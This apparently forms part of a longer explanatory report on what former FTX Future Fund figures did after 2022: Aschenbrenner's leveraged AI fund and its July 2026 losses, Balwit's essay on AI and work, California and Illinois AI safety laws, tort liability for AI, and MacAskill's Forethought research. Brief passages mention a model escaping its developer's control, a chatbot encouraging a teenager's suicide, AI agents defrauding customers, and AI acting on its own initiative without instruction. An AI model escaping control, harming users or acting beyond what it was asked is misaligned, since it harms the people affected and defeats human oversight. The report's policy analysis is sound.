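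### The hedge fund

In July 2024, Aschenbrenner, who had never managed money professionally, launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. Son reports that he raised $225 million from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

The fund's thesis came from the essay. On the day he released it, Aschenbrenner called AI "an industrial process" on the Dwarkesh Podcast and said it would need giant clusters, power plants and chip factories. The fund therefore bought shares in companies that supply those things, including the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the data-centre operator CoreWeave and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. It also bet against software companies such as Adobe, whose products he expected AI to replace. The fund bought a large stake in Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, before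 that company listed its shares.

Public filings showed only part of this. According to the data site Arkolith, the fund's filing for 31 March 2026 listed $3.9 billion of shares, $1.4 billion of call options, which gain when a share rises, and $8.5 billion of put options, which gain when it falls. These quarterly filings value options at the full value of the shares they cover, which can be many times what the fund paid for the options. They leave out private companies, ordinary short sales and borrowing, so investors who copied the fund from its filings could not see its greatest risk.

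That risk was leverage, or investing with borrowed money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, puts it at roughly four to one. Suppose a fund has $100 from investors, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. Its bank insists that it hold no more than four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, and issues a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, when it goes over. Leaving out interest and trading costs, two falls of 10% followed by a full recovery would work out like this:

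| Event | Shares held | Debt | Investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Shares fall 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 |
| Fund sells $120 of shares to meet the margin call | $240 | $180 | $60 |
| Shares fall another 10% | $216 | $180 | $36 |
| Fund sells $72 of shares | $144 | $108 | $36 |
| Shares return to their original price | $178 | $108 | $70 |

Someone who bought the same shares without borrowing would have their $100 back. The leveraged investors lose 30% even though the shares recover completely, because the margin calls forced the fund to sell near the bottom. The finance blog Streetwise Professor describes a further problem for a large fund, which is that its own sales push prices down and other traders who learn of its trouble sell before it can.

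### July 2026

By early July the fund was up 439% for the year, and on 24 July Aschenbrenner was inviting investors to add money by 1 August. But AI infrastructure shares were falling fast on worries about the cost of the build-out, while the software shares he had bet against were rising. His banks, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America, demanded more collateral. He approached several firms about buying a large block of shares and began negotiating to sell part of the Anthropic stake, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. After a night of talks, the investment firm Citadel bought much of the portfolio at about 10% below the market price, just before markets opened on Thursday 30 July.

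Reports differ on how much Citadel bought. According to some, it bought the fund's whole portfolio of public shares. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that it bought only the part financed with borrowed money. This fits better with the fund's November letter. According to Duprey (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month*, Aschenbrenner wrote in the letter that he had closed the short positions and sold about half the public long exposure. The fund kept its private holdings.

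The size of the loss is also unclear, because news reports give at least three figures for the fund's earlier size. Son reports a fall from $45 billion to about $10 billion "in assets". Zuckerman and colleagues give "well over $20 billion", and CTech, citing Reuters, describes a public share portfolio of roughly $16 billion that lost 67%.

The $20 billion figure is older. Barchart gave it alongside a return of 270% through May, and going from there to a 439% gain would alone have turned $20 billion into about $29 billion. New deposits, and the fact that the figure was given as "over" $20 billion, could account for much of the remaining difference. The $45 billion is therefore best understood as the peak at the start of July. It also appears to be what the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research calls net assets, the investors' own money after subtracting debts. The fund told investors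 it had lost an estimated $30 billion in July, which is 67% of $45 billion. If three-quarters of the $45 billion had been borrowed, investors would have had only about $11 billion to lose.

The 67% also applies to the whole fund and not only to its public shares, as CTech's wording suggests. A fund that is up 439% and then loses 67% is still up 78% on the year, close to the gain of around 80% given in Aschenbrenner's July letter. The dollar figures still don't match, since a $30 billion loss from $45 billion leaves $15 billion, not the reported $10 billion. The often-repeated loss of $35 billion seems to come from subtracting one reported total from the other.

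That remaining gain went only to people who had invested by January. Anyone who invested at the start of July lost about two thirds of their money within a month.

### After the sale

Aschenbrenner took responsibility in his July letter, though he also blamed short sellers who had targeted his holdings. He stopped borrowing, and by August he had made a new $400 million investment. The fund's filing for 30 September showed more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, along with smaller positions in similar businesses, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and a further 11% in November.

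Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held the shares. If it did, it lost about $275 million on them, less than 3% of a $10 billion fund. Aschenbrenner had not borrowed to buy his largest disclosed shareholding this time, so he could have withstood a worse fall in it than July's.

The fund now manages more than $10 billion and keeps about half of it in Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That holding makes the fund safe from margin calls but heavily dependent on one company. The fund has grown from eight employees to about 30 and is looking for a chief risk officer. In Dina's account of the November letter, Aschenbrenner promised "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". Yet he has already discussed new loans with banks and may raise more money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational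 Awareness relaunch*.

The July loss is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Models did not get worse that month, and some of the shares recovered soon after the sale. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run, provided the gambler knows the true odds. An overconfident gambler bets too much and can go broke even while winning most bets.

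But the trade depended on more than AI progress. Aschenbrenner also had to be right that chip, power and data-centre companies would keep the profits, and that their share prices did not already reflect this. AI could advance exactly as he expects while competition wipes out those profits. In his November letter, he accepts something close to this about Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, since he thinks AI that designs chips could erode its advantage. According to Duprey, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS similarly warns that competition could push down prices faster than costs for the developers Aschenbrenner still favours. The fund's earlier gains of more than 1,000% were weaker evidence of his foresight about AI than his admirers supposed, both for this reason and because leverage had multiplied those gains too.

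The comparison with FTX is only partly fair, because FTX took customers' deposits, whereas this fund lost money that its investors had given it to put at risk. But FTX had no risk department, and four years later Aschenbrenner was running tens of billions of dollars without a chief risk officer.

### Balwit at Anthropic

As of late November 2026, Balwit was chief of staff to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Varun writes that she is Amodei's only direct report, while the rest of the company reports to his sister Daniela, its president. Her influence is hard to trace from outside because it would appear mainly in his decisions, but her views on AI and work are public.

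Avital Balwit wrote about AI and work in *My Last Five Years of Work*, an essay published in Palladium magazine in May 2024. She was 25 and wrote that the next three years might be the last in which she worked. She thought knowledge workers were in denial. They pointed to the shrinking list of things that language models did badly, such as writing prize-winning books, even though most people cannot do those things either. She argued that employers care whether the model is better than the person who would otherwise do the task.

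She expected AI to take over remote work first, including copywriting, tax preparation and customer service, then much of software and contract law. Electricians, gardeners and hairdressers would keep their jobs longer because robotics was improving more slowly. Workers such as priests, counsellors and carers for the elderly might keep theirs even after machines could do the work well, because people want a human being.

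Most of the essay is about whether people could be happy without work. Unemployment makes people sadder, sicker and more anxious today, but Balwit argued that this may be because they lose income and feel ashamed. These causes might not apply if everyone lost their job but had enough to live on. She cited a study by Scott Schieman, Quan Mai and Ryu Won Kang of Canadians temporarily laid off early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Their distress rose at first, but then fell to no more than that of people still working, and many treated the break as a forced holiday.

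The study helps separate the effects of shame from those of joblessness, but it is weak evidence of how people would fare in a world without jobs. The workers expected to go back, and most wanted to. Time off is pleasant partly because it is temporary, and a few months without work cannot show how people would find status or purpose over several decades.

Her argument depends even more on her assumption about income. She deliberately set aside how people would be paid. Without an answer, the psychological question hardly arises, because people who cannot afford rent will be miserable whatever they think of leisure. Most households today live on wages, which also give workers bargaining power that a government grant would not.

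Some economists doubt that paid work would disappear. Noah Smith had argued two months earlier, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. Computing power is limited, so its owners would use it where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. The argument holds only if computing power stays scarce. If chips became cheap enough, people would still have work by the same logic, but at wages too low to live on.

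Balwit's three years end in the spring of 2027. With American unemployment at 4.1%, a general end to employment by then looks very unlikely, though the period in her title runs until 2029 and she was writing mainly about her own kind of job. Aschenbrenner expects much the same for white-collar workers. He told Witt that the value of a human skill rises for a while, then collapses once AI masters it. Lutz reports that he advises his younger sisters to study the classics. Daniela Amodei also thinks the humanities will matter more than ever, while Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir and a philosopher by training, expects AI to destroy jobs in them. Both could be right if the humanities are worth studying even for people who no longer need them to earn a living, which is close to the future Balwit hoped for.

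## Beckstead, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill after 2022: AI laws, liability and research

The other three members of the team have worked on AI from outside the companies that develop it. Beckstead runs a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Ramakrishnan, a law professor, studies who should pay when AI causes harm, and MacAskill researches how society should prepare for AI that outperforms people.

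### Beckstead and the Secure AI Project

After FTX collapsed, Beckstead worked as a consultant on AI safety and governance. He then became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the dangers of AI. By February 2025, according to his personal page, *About Me*, he had founded the Secure AI Project, which he leads.

The group's first major success was a California law, SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a panel of experts for recommendations. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, based the narrower SB 53 on the panel's report. The Secure AI Project sponsored it along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help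 develop it and lobby for it. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said in an Encode press release that the bill would let the public see how the largest developers handle safety.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to:

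- publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce catastrophic risks and protect model weights, and then follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
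- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for reporting serious dangers.

Developers choose their own tests and safeguards under the law, which sets no required level of safety for models, but the state's attorney general can sue them for breaking their published commitments or misleading the public. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, because they could be sued for breaking any commitment they publish. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

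Earlier, tougher versions had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both to reduce opposition. Without audits, outsiders have to rely largely on whistleblowers and the companies' own reports. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI quotes the governor's own experts, who wrote that "Transparency alone is insufficient". New York then passed a very similar law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that neither law explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive.

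### Illinois and the missing auditors

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Secure AI Project backed the audit requirement and asked for changes to the bill. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators responded to concerns from the project, Anthropic and others by clarifying who could carry out an audit and what it should cover.

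Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year, and it cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can read the company's unredacted safety documents, though the company may require this to be done on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material failures and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

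Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, compare the new law with California's. These are the main differences:

| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

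The main objection was that nobody is qualified to do the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, said that no company in the United States is accredited to audit frontier models. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project replied that the work could be done by small specialist firms that already evaluate AI systems and by large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG (The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*).

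Wisor's reply shows that competent people exist, but not that they would all apply the same test. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules that other companies also follow. The Illinois law requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but TechNet, another industry group, complained that AI safety has no established national standards. The lack of standards is a good reason to delay the audits, as Illinois did, but a weak reason to abandon them, because auditors have little incentive to develop a common method until companies have to hire them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded a nonprofit to promote independent audits, said that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)).

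Independent auditors may be harder to find than competent ones. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the specialist testing groups and make up most of their staff. Many of these former employees probably still own shares in their old companies, and the groups need the developers' permission to test their models. Illinois bans financial ties between the auditing firm and the developer, but for individual members of the audit team it requires only that the report disclose their conflicts of interest.

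NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year, even if its auditor were completely independent.

### The endorsement of Tom Steyer

In 2026 the Secure AI Project endorsed Tom Steyer, a billionaire and former hedge fund manager, for governor of California. Beckstead said in a statement released by Steyer's campaign that Steyer was the only candidate with an explicit plan for AI. He cited Steyer's support for mandatory safety testing before a model goes on sale, mandatory minimum safety standards, and a sovereign wealth fund to share the economic gains from AI. The testing and minimum standards would go well beyond SB 53, which lets developers set their own, so Beckstead evidently regards the law he helped pass as only a start.

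Steyer spent more than $200 million, according to Fox News' *Billionaire Tom Steyer ends California governor campaign after falling short* (2026), but lost in the June primary. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, and Steve Hilton, a Republican, took the top two places and advanced to the November election. The result is poor evidence of what voters think about regulating AI, because Steyer had never held elected office and, according to Washington's *In California, a Former Biden Official Will Face Fox News Personality* (2026), built his campaign around redistributing wealth.

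### Ramakrishnan on negligence

Ramakrishnan is now an associate professor at Yale Law School. His 2026 article is about tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. In it, he thanks Aschenbrenner, Balwit and Beckstead for suggestions and conversations, so the former colleagues have kept in touch about AI policy.

Negligence is the most general tort. A person or company commits it by failing to take reasonable care and thereby injuring someone. The injured person must normally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Many scholars think this is too lenient for AI and would rely on one of three other rules:

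- Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts have traditionally applied it to activities such as blasting.
- Products liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products.
- Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Applied to AI, it would treat the model somewhat like an employee.

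Ramakrishnan argues that these rules rest on assumptions that do not fit general-purpose models. Products liability depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing, one stolen because the developer had protected it badly, or many of the models that developers release for anyone to download. Vicarious liability would require courts to decide when software had behaved wrongly, although nobody has settled how careful a "reasonable" AI should be. Negligence covers all these cases because it depends on the developer's care, not on how the model reached the victim.

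His argument against strict liability is that it ignores benefits the developer cannot charge for. Suppose criminals use a company's model to shut down hospital equipment, and the injured patients sue the company. The figures here are invented. The company expects to earn $3 million from the model, while the public would gain $100 million because other people use it to find and repair security flaws. Without precautions, criminals would cause an expected $10 million of injuries. Screening users would cost $1 million and reduce the injuries to $4 million, so a court would probably regard screening as reasonable care. The company's expected profit or loss would be:

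| Company's choice | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Release without screening | $7 million loss | $3 million loss |
| Release with screening | $2 million loss | $2 million profit |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 |

Under strict liability, the company withholds the model, and the public loses $100 million in benefits to avoid $4 million in injuries. Under negligence, the company screens its users and releases the model. If it skipped the screening, it would owe $6 million for the injuries that screening would have prevented.

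The example also shows the weaknesses of negligence. The patients who suffer the remaining $4 million of injuries get nothing from the company, though they did nothing wrong. The court also needs to know what screening would have cost and achieved, and the company holds most of that information. Strict liability tends to keep such products off the market, which might be an advantage for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, favours strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI.

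Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence law in two ways. First, he would give developers a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Currently, a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no claim against a careless developer, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. Second, he would make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the family could put the case to a jury without first finding an expert to explain what the developer had done wrong. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss such a suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a teenager's death, and the parties later agreed to settle.

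Both changes are close to an idea Ramakrishnan developed with Cullen O'Keefe, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. Otherwise, someone who wanted to commit a crime could get unlimited help from agents with no conscience or fear of prison. The agents would have legal duties without needing legal rights. But laws are often vague, and some governments pass unjust ones, so developers would still have to decide which laws an agent must obey and how strictly.

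Ramakrishnan also has a role in the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The institute's judges, lawyers and professors write statements of the law that American courts often follow, so the project could influence judges more directly than an article could.

### Why liability is not enough

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan published *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI* in the Wall Street Journal. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In a footnote to the 2026 article, he writes that these capabilities "are now emerging" and concludes that lawsuits cannot be the main protection against them.

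Liability can discourage AI developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, because what they find could become evidence in lawsuits against them. Ramakrishnan calls this perverse, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

The threat of a lawsuit also weakens when the possible harm is more than the company could pay for. A company worth $10 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it. While it waits for the verdict, it has little left to lose, so it may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. An AI company could race even faster to build a more powerful model.

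Legislatures could reduce these problems by allowing extra damages against developers that had not hired independent investigators, or by making their directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do it well. That check would be more demanding than the Illinois audit, which measures a company against its own framework. In 2025 he and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed applying such rules to companies rather than individual models, and argued that an early task for regulators was to find out how large the risks are.

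The case against relying on lawsuits is convincing, but regulators would face one of the same obstacles. Ramakrishnan writes that experts outside the industry know far less than the developers, and that many depend on the developers for access. A new agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

### MacAskill at Forethought

MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford before becoming a senior research fellow at Forethought. He co-founded the research group to study the transition to superintelligent AI. When Forethought announced its launch, a reader asked why it had not named the two wealthy donors funding it.

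In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimated that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI can do the work of researchers, this growth would add directly to research in science and engineering. Governments would then have to make decisions much faster. At ten times the historical speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

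The paper therefore covers much more than losing control of AI. Forethought's *Our research* lists new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to hold power, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI systems that understand them better, since some decisions will come before such systems are available. For example, a small group that had already used AI to seize power would have no need to take those systems' advice.

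As with Aschenbrenner's forecast, the need for experiments could slow this down. Companies also have to build factories and get permission to sell what they make. If these steps stay slow, governments will have longer to deal with each problem. But some problems on the list, such as AI-assisted dictatorship, could arise from software alone.

In his *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, MacAskill argues that improving the future humanity will have if it survives may matter more than making sure it survives, the usual longtermist focus. In his model, the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future would be if it did, as a share of the best possible future.

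Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, but a surviving future would achieve only 10% of its potential. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the same 20% risk of extinction, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first.

MacAskill defends the low 10% figure by arguing that a single moral mistake could waste most of the future's value. For instance, a rich and peaceful society might mistreat vast numbers of digital minds without realising that they could suffer. He doubts that people will simply converge on the right values, though he thinks groups with different values could each get much of what they want by bargaining.

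The conclusion depends heavily on the starting numbers. If the chance of survival were 20% and a surviving future would achieve half its potential, guaranteeing survival would add 0.4 and perfecting the future only 0.1. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone should therefore still put survival first. The calculation also measures only the size of each problem, not how much anyone can do about it. People know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, but much less about how to improve a civilisation thousands of years from now, and later generations may undo any improvement.

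Another objection is political. People disagree deeply about what the best future would be, and anyone trying to bring it about might impose their values on everyone else. MacAskill shares this worry. Much of his practical advice is about keeping options open and preventing any small group from taking control, which would be useful under many moral views. This advice is also the part of the project that depends least on his estimates.

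His work in 2026 has been more practical. He wrote *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness* with Moorhouse and two pieces with Tom Davidson about how AI systems should behave (Forethought's *William MacAskill*). In one of these, *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial*, they defend AI that sometimes acts for the good of society without being told to. Another article, with Davidson and Mia Taylor, is about moral public goods, which are outcomes that many people would like for ethical reasons but that no one wants enough to pay for alone. In a February interview, MacAskill said that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than any single actor doing so, which conflicts with Aschenbrenner's proposal for an American project. In July he and Davidson discussed whether large donors should save their money for the intelligence explosion (Forethought's *Follow our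 research*).

The influence of this research is hard to judge. Forethought says it advises staff at frontier AI companies. It also says its work was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the world's problems, which lists extreme concentration of power second. But MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so the ranking is better evidence of his influence within effective altruism than outside it.
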